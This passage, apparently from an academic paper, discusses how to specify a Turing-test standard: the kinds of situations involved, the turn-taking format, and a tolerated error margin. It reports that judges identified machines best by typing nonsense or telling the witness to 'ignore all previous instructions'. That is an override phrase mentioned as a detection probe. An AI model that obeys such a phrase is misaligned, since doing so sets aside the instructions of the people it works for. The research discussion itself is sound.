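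The test would also need a range of situations. In AI-by-Learning, situations come from human life, but in a Turing test the judge chooses the questions. Jones and Bergen found that judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, which people seldom say to one another. A program might imitate ordinary conversation closely and still fail on such questions. The proof that learning from everyday samples is hard therefore applies to the judge's test only if the judge's questions resemble everyday situations, or if the standard also requires success in everyday situations. The format matters too, and *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) criticises strict turn-taking because people often send several messages in a row or interrupt themselves.

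Finally, the standard would need a tolerated error, meaning the largest advantage the judge may have. Requiring exactly zero would be too strict, since two people also differ from each other. One could follow Turing and compare the judge's success against the machine with the judge's success in a game between people. For a theorem about growing situations, the tolerance could be a constant, such as five percentage points, or it could shrink as n grows. A constant is useful because experimenters can test it.

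Unlike the present proof, a proof for a stricter standard could start from a hard problem on which bad programs do much better than a coin toss. It would still have to show that human behaviour contains such a problem.
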